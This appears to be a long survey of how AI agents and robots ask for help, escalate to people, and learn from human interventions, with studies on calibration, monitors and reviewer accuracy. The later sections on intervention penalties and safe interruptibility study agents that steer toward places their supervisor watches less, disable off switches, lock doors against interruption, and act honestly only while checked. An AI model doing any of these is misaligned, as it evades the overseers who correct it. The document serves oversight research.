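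If the rates of missed failures and false alarms are both limited, it is possible to estimate how often an alarm is correct. If at least 60% of failing runs and at most 20% of successful ones trigger an alarm, and half of all runs fail, then at least 75% of alarms are correct. If only 5% of runs fail, this minimum drops to about 14%.

An alarm in this study counts as early even if it comes at the moment of failure. That may be soon enough for software that can pause the robot before its next movement, but not for a person who needs several seconds to respond. The researchers show a few examples in which the alarm paused the robot and a correction led to success, but they did not measure how often this works.

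### *Act or Escalate?*

Language models can also decide whether to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models from four families on predictions about real human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two movies a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose either to act on it or to *escalate* by passing the decision to a person.

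Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the hint to estimate each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which would escalate more often than not even at 100% accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, for example, is in the same family as GPT-5-mini but had a threshold of 91%.

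The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The inferred confidence was higher than actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loans and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

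These confidence figures are rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so the same rate can correspond to several levels of confidence.

To see what would improve the decisions, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assumed that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice.

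| Change to the test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The prompt states the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| The model reasons for longer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The low scores in the first row are partly unfair because the models were not given the costs. Stating the costs helped Qwen3.5-9B only when it was also allowed to reason about them.

Additional training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and escalating if the result was above 1. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the movie task, which was not in its training data.

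Without the hint, though, the model made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. It still made the right decision about 84% of the time, but that average includes tests where an error costs up to 50 times as much as escalating. At 50 times, a model should escalate unless it is at least 98% accurate, so a rough estimate is enough. When an error cost four times as much, the model decided correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to compare costs but not to recognize its own errors.

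### Agents that operate a screen

In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a phone-operating agent to rate its confidence in each action from 1 to 5 and ask for help when the rating is below a threshold. To make the training labels, they had GPT-4o score each tap or swipe proposed by an earlier version of the agent, then checked and corrected the records. If GPT-4o made the same mistake as the agent, the step could still have received a high score unless the check caught it.

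The original agent completed 26% of 50 tasks on real phones. The new agent completed 32% when GPT-4o answered its requests for help and 70% when a person did. Both tests used the same method for deciding when to ask, so most of the improvement depended on who answered. GPT-4o working alone completed 36%, which helps explain why its answers improved the results so little.

A low confidence rating doesn't tell the person what is wrong, and the person may have to operate the phone to fix it. In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an agent to ask a specific question, such as which of two matching contacts the user means. They first tested whether existing agents could sort screens into normal ones and four kinds that call for a question, such as those where the user has left out information. The existing agents were right 47% to 61% of the time. An agent that always answered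 "normal" would have been right about 40% of the time, close to the worst of them. The trained agent was right 80% of the time.

### Handing over to a stronger model

An agent that asks for help early avoids wasted work, but waiting gives it more evidence about whether it needs help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes this choice for a small language model that can pass a task to a larger one partway through writing its answer. The choice is an *optimal-stopping* problem, in which the aim is to find the best time to stop collecting evidence and act.

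Let $B_t$ be the small model's estimated chance of success after $t$ of $T$ tokens, and $q$ the larger model's chance of success. An error costs $L$, a handover costs $\gamma$, and each further token costs $\kappa$. Handing over now is cheaper than finishing alone when

$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

At the last token, this is the earlier cost threshold, adjusted for a helper who sometimes fails. With $q = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.15$ and $L = 1$, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below 75%.

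Before the last token, the formula doesn't account for the option of handing over later. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model starts with a 60% chance of success and the formula's first threshold is about 83%, so the model hands over 62% of tasks after a single token. Under the optimal policy, the model waits longer because another token takes little compute and may show whether it will succeed. The optimal threshold stays below 10% for most of the answer and jumps to 75% at the end. This policy hands over 40% of tasks and gets 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for the formula.

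Shaikh also proves that, for the simple formula, the extra loss from a poor estimate is at most $L$ times the average gap between the estimated and true values of $B_t$. Confident errors make this gap large. When 30% of the small model's failures in the simulation looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, although it needed as much help as before.

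Shaikh concludes from this that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. That follows if the helper is equally likely to succeed on every task, but Zhang and colleagues found in ALFWorld that good calibration was not enough when the helper's success varied. The helper's success also varied in Shaikh's own test on 257 programming problems. The larger model solved 81% of all the problems but only 56% of those the smaller one had failed, so a threshold based on the 81% would overstate the value of handing problems over to the larger model.

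In the test, the pair of models solved about 75% of the problems. The small model alone solved 62% and used slightly more tokens. Waiting for each answer to finish before deciding took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These results suggest that monitoring an answer in progress saves tokens, but they are not evidence for the optimal-stopping policy, because the test used a fixed threshold.

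Good timing may matter less when an agent can hand over one step at a time. In Piatrashyn and colleagues' household tasks, a small model succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% when it passed its most uncertain actions, about 15% of the total, to GPT-5.2. Passing on a similar number of actions at random gave 77.0%, so most of the improvement came from having a stronger helper at all.

Much of the reasoning also applies when the helper is a person. The cost threshold has the same form, and the agent may still gain by waiting for more evidence. But a person's reliability varies, while Shaikh assumes the helper's is constant. People may also know things that no larger model does, such as the user's unstated preferences.

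Waiting is also riskier for a robot or software agent, which can cause damage while it collects evidence, whereas Shaikh's small model does no harm before it finishes its answer. A person needs lead time, unlike the larger model, which starts immediately, so the agent has to ask for help when its evidence may still be weak. In the programming test, the estimate of success was no better than guessing at the start of an answer and was most informative only at the end.

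## Training agents on past interventions

Even when a request for help comes too late, the software can record what the person did. Suppose the delivery robot scrapes along a door frame until its supervisor takes the controls, backs it up and steers it through the middle. The robot can be trained on the supervisor's steering, which shows a better action for that position, and on its own behavior in the seconds before the takeover, which the supervisor would not accept.

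Records of past interventions cover situations that ordinary demonstrations rarely include. A robot that has only learned to copy good driving may drift slightly off course, reach a position that no demonstrator was in, and make a larger error there. Luo, Dong and colleagues explain in *RLIF* (2023) that the accumulated error can grow with the square of the task's length. In a family of methods called DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for the situations the robot actually gets into, and the error then grows only in proportion to the length.

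### Learning what a supervisor would block

The simplest thing to learn from the records is when the person steps in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with agents learning to play Atari games. The agents used *reinforcement learning*, meaning they tried actions and came to favor those that led to more reward, in this case points.

The researchers defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched a slowed-down game and blocked every action about to cause that outcome. The software replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over from the person for the rest of the training.

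| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

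Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognize danger there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A classifier that predicts interventions well on past behavior can therefore fail later, because the agent's behavior changes and its rewards may lead it into situations that the classifier misjudges.

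When the researchers penalized catastrophes without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent seems to have forgotten the penalty. Once it avoided the bottom of the screen, its new experience no longer included the penalty, and it eventually tried to go there again. When the researchers stopped the learning and had the agent always choose its most probable action, it stopped trying to go there.

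The labor cost was the main obstacle to wider use. Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time to check one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. But after the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days. The better the agent already is, the longer a person has to watch to collect each further example of what it does wrong.

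Handing over to the Blocker still saved a lot of work. According to a short version of the paper from 2018, labeling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours. At that rate, a person would have needed 500 hours to watch all 5 million frames of training. (The paper gives 125 hours, which does not follow from its own figures.)

### Asking for help when stuck

A person doesn't have to watch constantly if the agent can tell when it is stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that can get into states they cannot get out of without help, for example by knocking an object off a table. The paper calls these states irreversible, although a person can reverse them, in this case by putting the object back.

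The PAINT method trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the current state is reversible. When the estimate falls below 50%, the agent asks a person to reset the scene. The agent also gets its lowest reward for entering an irreversible state, so it learns to avoid such states.

The person has to label some states for the classifier, but far fewer than the agent visits. Once a state is irreversible, every later state is too until the reset, so the person can find the change by labeling the middle of the recording first. For example, if an object fell off a table during the recording but is still on it at the midpoint, the fall came later, and the person next labels the middle of the second half. Finding the fall in a recording of 100,000 steps takes about 17 labels.

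The agent needed 80 resets and 1,021 labels for a mug-placing task, and 124 resets and 2,083 labels for a peg-insertion task. This is roughly one reset per 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many resets.

In a maze, the classifier labeled the path to the goal reversible and everywhere else irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. These errors helped training by keeping the agent on the path, but they made the classifier a wrong estimate of when the agent needed a person. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may not identify them, which would delay the request for help. They tested the method only in simulation.

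### One cycle of deployment and retraining

The Blocker and PAINT's classifier learn when a person is needed. Sirius, a system for robot arms, also learns from what the person does after taking over. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe a cycle that repeats while the robot works:

1. A person demonstrates the task by remote control, and the software trains a first policy to copy the demonstrations.
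2. The robot does the task while an operator watches and takes over if it makes a mistake or is about to.
3. The software sorts every recorded step into one of four classes: demonstrations, the robot's own actions, interventions, and the 15 steps before each intervention.
4. It gives each class a weight that sets how strongly those steps influence training.
5. It trains a new policy on all the data so far, while the robot keeps working with the current one. The new policy then replaces the old one, and the cycle returns to step 2.

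The weights make interventions count for half of the training data and exclude the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's own actions make up the rest. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 steps, the weights would be:

| Class | Steps | Original share | New share | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot's own actions | 7,000 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
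| Interventions | 800 | 8% | 50% | 6.25 |
| Steps before interventions | 200 | 2% | 0% | 0 |

The 15 excluded steps cover about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. A slower operator would leave some of the robot's mistakes in the data as acceptable behavior, while one who took over early would cause the software to discard good actions. Giving the excluded steps a weight of zero stops the robot from copying them but does not teach it to avoid them.

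Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a column and hanging a tool, and two physical ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. They compared it with an earlier method that also emphasized interventions, plain imitation, and reinforcement learning from recorded data. After three rounds, the Sirius policy working alone had the highest success rate on all four tasks. It beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the physical robot. The physical result comes from one training run per method and 32 trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

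The operator intervened in a smaller share of steps each round, and the share fell further than with the earlier intervention-based method. With the operator's help, the robot completed every task. But the operator still had to watch throughout, which the workload measure doesn't count. Each task also had only one operator, whose caution and skill would have affected the results.

Sirius performed just as well with most of its data deleted, as long as the runs with the most interventions were kept. For the nut task, 500 runs out of more than 3,000 were enough. This suggests that a company could store mainly the runs that went badly, at least once its robot handles the routine parts well.

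### A better agent or better-timed calls

In a follow-up, *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) added a monitor that calls the operator when it predicts trouble, so the operator doesn't have to watch constantly. At each moment, the monitor simulates 200 possible futures, ten steps ahead. It calls for help if these futures look unlike anything in the demonstrations, or if a classifier repeatedly predicts failure. The classifier learns from the steps just before past interventions, so training it doesn't require letting the robot fail.

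The table gives the success rates of the robot and operator together in the third round. ThriftyDAgger is an earlier method that asks for help when a situation seems new or risky.

| Task | Sirius with monitor | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing (physical) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (physical) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

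The researchers kept the number of interventions similar for both methods, so extra help does not explain the monitor's better results. However, an operator watched the monitor's entire first round to provide labels, which ThriftyDAgger did not have.

Comparing these success rates also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a more capable robot that needed less help and how much came from calling for help at better moments, because the two methods trained different policies and used different rules for calling. PAINT's low number of resets is ambiguous in the same way, because its agent learned both to avoid getting stuck and to recognize when it was stuck.

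The original Sirius study tested the robot without any help, which isolates the robot's own ability. To isolate the timing of the calls for help, researchers can keep the robot's policy fixed and change only the monitor. Liu and colleagues did this in simulation with the third-round policy. The full monitor led to more successes than either of its two parts alone, one of which detects unfamiliar situations while the other predicts failure. Since the policy was the same, the difference must have come from the calls. Each version of the monitor should also get the same amount of help, because a monitor can raise the success rate just by calling more often.

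Saunders and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the monitor fixed and changing the agent. They applied their Pong Blocker to agents it had not seen during training, including one previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe. This is encouraging, but the catastrophe in Pong was unusually easy to recognize.

A complete experiment would combine the two tests. Suppose a company retrains both its robot and its monitor, then tries all four combinations with the same number of calls:

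| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old robot | 70% | 80% |
| New robot | 85% | 90% |

The new robot adds 15 percentage points with the old monitor but only 10 with the new one, because the new monitor would have caught some of the failures the robot avoids. If the company tested only the old pair and the new pair, it would see a 20-point gain but couldn't tell where it came from.

A monitor seems able to time its calls for help well without closely matching a person's timing. In a separate test, an operator watched the robot and intervened when necessary, and the researchers compared those moments with the monitor's predictions. The overlap was between 0.21 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.20 for the other methods. The success rate can be high even when overlap is low, if the calls still come while help is useful.

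### Learning from imperfect corrections

Sirius treats every intervention as worth copying and every step shortly before one as worthless. The strongest recent methods instead evaluate each action by its effect. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025), from Physical Intelligence, trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts.

The RECAP method first trains a *value function*, which estimates from the camera images how close the robot is to finishing. If the robot drops a cup, the estimate falls. The software then compares the outcome of each action with the value function's estimate and labels the action as an improvement or not. The model trains on both good and bad actions, with these labels attached, so that it can later produce the kind labeled as an improvement.

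On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, both far longer runs than the earlier systems attempted. These results are for the whole method, and much of the gain may have come from the robot's own practice rather than from human corrections.

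Others have focused on the quality of the corrections. Operators find humanoid robots hard to control, so their interventions can be hesitant or wrong. *ROVE* (2026) also uses a value function to select the useful parts of each intervention. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent the correction would be. For example, people might always lower a peg at the same angle but approach from different sides. The robot would then stay close to that angle and be free to find its own approach.

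*OopsieRecover* (2026) tries to infer the reason for a correction. If a person takes over because the robot is tilting a mug, a vision-language model might propose the rule "do not tilt the mug while placing it". The system checks proposed rules against the recording and applies them in later tasks without retraining the robot. Competence-aware systems search for missing features in a similar way, but a new feature mainly changes when the system asks for human input, while these rules change how the robot acts.

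*HIL-UMI* (2026) points out that current methods rely on physical robots for their final corrections, which makes it expensive to collect data from many users in many places.

### When each intervention carries a penalty

Sometimes the human's correction is a poor example to copy. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied this would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have slowed down much earlier.

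Their method therefore learns from the decision to intervene. The action just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then finds behavior that minimizes interventions. The car can learn to slow down early even if its driver never demonstrates how. On average, the method did two to three times as well as the best DAgger variants, and its advantage grew when the expert was less skilled. Most of these tests used programs as supervisors, though the researchers also had a person supervise a physical robot.

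The method assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the agent acts badly. This can be true overall and still leave the agent with an incentive to avoid the supervisor's attention. Suppose the delivery robot can use a front entrance, where the supervisor sees most of its errors, or a back entrance, where the supervisor sees few of them:

| Per 100 trips | Front entrance | Back entrance |
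|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that lead to an intervention | 9 | 2 |
| Errors that nobody corrects | 1 | 8 |
| Total reward | −9 | −2 |

The robot makes the same number of errors at both entrances, but training would favor the back one. It would still favor the back entrance if the robot made four times as many errors there, since 40 errors would lead to only eight interventions. The robot only has to try both entrances and receive fewer penalties at one, which doesn't require any concept of a supervisor.

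A planner that penalizes overrides, such as the one in competence-aware systems, could make the same choice if its feedback profile correctly predicted fewer overrides at the back.

### Safely interruptible agents

Interventions can create this incentive even without an explicit penalty. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, only to keep it dry, and the robot earns nothing. The average reward for working outside is therefore at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers wanted it to go out.

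Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. It should learn the behavior that would be best if nobody interrupted it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

To achieve this, they first treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own actions, not as an event in its environment. The result then depends on how the agent learns. Many agents keep an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target made up of the immediate reward, $r$, and the estimated value of what comes next. Two standard algorithms calculate the target differently:

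$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \\
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{actual}})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent gets to take it, while Sarsa uses the action that actually happens.

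Suppose going through a doorway is worth 10, but the supervisor stops the robot there half the time, and stopping is worth 2. Ignoring $\gamma$, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to reaching the doorway, while Sarsa assigns it 6, the average of 10 and 2. If another route is worth 8, a robot trained with Q-learning will go to the doorway, but one trained with Sarsa will take the other route. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by calculating its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the supervisor has imposed a different one.

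The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A supervisor who always stopped the robot at the doorway would prevent it from learning what is on the other side, so interruptions must still allow some exploration. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents learning together.

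Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealized agent, which can learn to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. Their proof is a counterexample to the argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being shut down because it would lose reward. However, the idealized agent is impossible to build.

These results cover reward that an agent loses because someone changes its actions, but not a penalty for the intervention itself. If each intervention gives a reward of −1, the robot's reward depends directly on what the supervisor notices, so Q-learning would also come to favor the back entrance.

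### Which training rules create the incentive

According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Q-learning and Sarsa differ because Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one way of acting while following another, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning it learns about the behavior it follows. The paper also listed policy gradients, a family of methods now widely used to train language models, among the on-policy methods that are not safely interruptible.

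*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction does not predict which agents respond to interventions. The paper extends the usual planning model with a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without a supervisor, this is the probability that the policy chooses $a$ in $s$. The function can also represent a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding what to allow.

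The model distinguishes two ways an agent could avoid intervention. It could move to states where the supervisor interferes less, as the delivery robot does by choosing the back entrance. Or it could change its policy so that the policy looks acceptable to the supervisor.

Langlois and Everitt illustrated both with a small simulation. The agent chooses between a practice task and a real one. In either task, it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work scores 0 in the practice task and 2 in the real one, while exploiting the flaw scores 1 and 3. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the practice task. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

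| Training rule | Task chosen | Behavior in practice | Behavior in the real task | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Sarsa with the agent's own next action | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Sarsa with the actual next action | Practice | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | 3 |

Agents trained with the first two rules ignore the supervisor and get caught every time. One rule is off-policy and the other on-policy, so that distinction cannot explain the behavior. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one that would change the agent's current action, so the agent moves to the task without oversight. *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. They find the policy that behaves honestly when the supervisor checks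 and exploits the flaw afterward. For each rule, all 100 training runs gave the same result.

The important factor is therefore the quantity that the training rule optimizes. A rule that maximizes the total reward actually received will favor behavior that exploits anything affecting that reward, including gaps in supervision. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that get caught may be preferable, despite their low scores, because they reveal the flaw in the reward.

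### Proposed remedies and their costs

A developer could choose a training rule that ignores interventions, but it would also ignore other changes to the agent's actions. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The agents that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Developers can sometimes train an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's actions as modifications, but they need to know in advance which changes belong in each category.

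An agent that ignores interventions defeats the purpose of training on them, because it doesn't learn to need fewer.

An agent can learn to prevent interruptions even if its learning is switched off during them. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains that the agent might still discover, while nobody is interrupting it, that locking a door leads to longer runs and more reward. It could learn this without ever learning about the button that stops it.

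*Parenting* (2019) replaces the reward with the judgment of a person, who looks at short clips of possible behavior and chooses the better one. The agent therefore loses no reward when it is interrupted, and the person would presumably never choose a clip in which it disables its off switch. This depends on the person recognizing what the agent is doing, which is easy in a small grid and much harder with thousands of lines of code.

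Training a robot to copy corrections, as Sirius does, also avoids directly penalizing it when the operator catches an error. But errors the operator misses stay in the training data as acceptable robot actions, so the robot may keep making them.

Another option is to separate the penalty from the intervention. A company could record all the delivery robot's trips, review a random sample, and penalize the errors it finds whether or not anyone intervened at the time. If the reviewers caught errors equally well at both entrances, the robot would lose 10 points per 100 reviewed trips at either one, so it would gain nothing by using the back.

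## Whether better prediction makes the whole system more reliable

Suppose the delivery company's robot gains nothing by avoiding its supervisor, and a predictor flags most of the trips on which the robot will need help. More packages will arrive only if people answer the calls in time and fix the problem. Basich and colleagues' campus simulations could not test this because they measured level-optimality rather than failures.

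### 135 reviews in 1,000 tasks

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 tasks, an agent would fail 50 if nobody stepped in. A predictor flags 80% of the failures (40 tasks) and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 (95 tasks), so people review 135 tasks. If they repair 90% of the failures they see, they fix 36. That leaves 14 failures, and the success rate rises from 95% to 98.6%.

If people reviewed 135 tasks chosen at random, they would come across about seven failures and repair six of them, for a success rate of about 95.6%. This is the same number of reviews as with the prediction, so the difference of three percentage points comes from the prediction.

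Reviewing all 1,000 tasks with the same care would do even better, at 99.5%. In this example, prediction doesn't raise the best result people can achieve, but it lets them get most of the improvement from full review with 13.5% of the reviews.

In general, if a share $b$ of tasks would fail, the success rate is

$$1 - b(1 - tr) - (1-b)fd,$$

where $t$ is the share of failures that the predictor flags, $r$ the share of those that people repair, $f$ the share of good tasks that it flags wrongly, and $d$ the share of those that people spoil. The table changes one assumption at a time.

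| Change to the example | Tasks reviewed | Success with the predictor | Success with as many random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 98.6% | 95.6% |
| Predictor flags only 50% of failures | 120 | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| Predictor wrongly flags 30% of good tasks | 325 | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| The same, but people have time for only 135 of the flagged tasks | 135 | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| People repair 60% of the failures they see | 135 | 97.4% | 95.4% |
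| People spoil 5% of the good tasks they review | 135 | 98.1% | 95.0% |

Extra false alarms do not lower the success rate if people have time to review every alarm, although they more than double the work here. When time is short, they use up reviews that would have caught failures, and more than half of the gain is lost.

The argument that better prediction makes a system more reliable therefore has four premises:

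1. The predictions hold on new cases.
2. The person is available in time.
3. The person's help improves on what the agent would have done.
4. People do not become less effective as calls grow rarer.

### New cases

A company chooses its predictor using old records, but the agent then works on tasks that those records don't include. For example, the probes of robot controllers gave much less early warning on new tasks than on familiar ones.

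A partial answer is to set the rule for calling in a person, then test it on new cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming for reliability five percentage points above the target to allow for luck, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of the estimated range for its reliability reached the target.

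Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. With the same margin and assumptions about clinicians, random reviews would have needed to cover roughly 48% of either system's answers. Using the system's confidence to choose what to review therefore saved work compared with random review for both systems, but about twice as much for Sonnet 5.

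The fresh cases still came from the same collection as the old ones, so the test can't show what would happen at a hospital with different patients. A company can watch for a drop in the predictor's accuracy by having people check a random sample of the tasks it did not flag, but the sample needs to be large. In the 1,000-task example, about 1.2% of unflagged tasks fail. If the predictor got worse and caught only half of all failures, that rate would rise to 2.8%. A sample of 100 would contain about one failure before the change and three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

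### Someone has to answer

If one call in five gets no answer in time, people repair about 29 of the 50 failures instead of 36, and the success rate drops to 97.9%. This calculation assumes the missed calls are spread evenly, but Waymo's cars sent many of their requests at once during the San Francisco power outage. A support team that is large enough on an average day may be far too small in such an hour, when the failures may also be the worst ones.

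When waiting is safe, the agent can wait for a human to answer, so a missed request only causes a delay. Otherwise, even a correct prediction is useless unless it comes early enough for the human to act.

Many companies probably limit the problem by keeping their agents' runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Longer runs would save more labor but give people fewer natural points to step in.

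### What reviewers miss

The same study found that 74% of the systems rely mainly on people to evaluate the work. In the 1,000-task example, those people repair 90% of the failures they see. Chatrath and colleagues also used 90%, which they assumed because no clinician reviewed the answers.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured a much lower rate. They had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, yet participants fixed the hidden defect in just 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

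At a repair rate of 39%, the predictor in the example would raise the success rate to 96.6% instead of 98.6%. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they did not (5.8 minutes), so a company that pushes its reviewers to work faster may get fewer repairs.

The figure was even lower in the experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the automatic classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier had let through. The testers caught just 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier flagged, or 15%. At that repair rate, the predictor in the example would achieve about 95.6%, the same as careful reviewers who picked tasks at random.

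However, the testers had no sign that anything was unusual about those commands. When a predictor calls someone to a task, the call itself is a sign that something may be wrong, and people do respond to such signs. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants readily identified the fault when the agent's code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. A call that describes the suspected problem may therefore lead to far more repairs than a routine request for approval.

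Better presentation doesn't always help, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in the usual list of the agent's steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

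Choosing which person to call on may work better. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

### When calls grow rarer

Reliable automation can make supervisors complacent and leaves them with less practice at the work they may have to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this loss of practice one of the "ironies of automation".

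Complacency matters most where someone was already watching every task. Suppose a supervisor watches all 1,000 tasks and repairs 40 of the 50 failures. If the company adds the predictor and the supervisor relies completely on its alarms, the supervisor repairs only 36. The system is then slightly less reliable, though the supervisor does far less work.

Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that alertness fades quickly. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after one with a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a single correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%). If the effect is real, people who get a call once a week will usually have lost any alertness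 they gained from the last failure.

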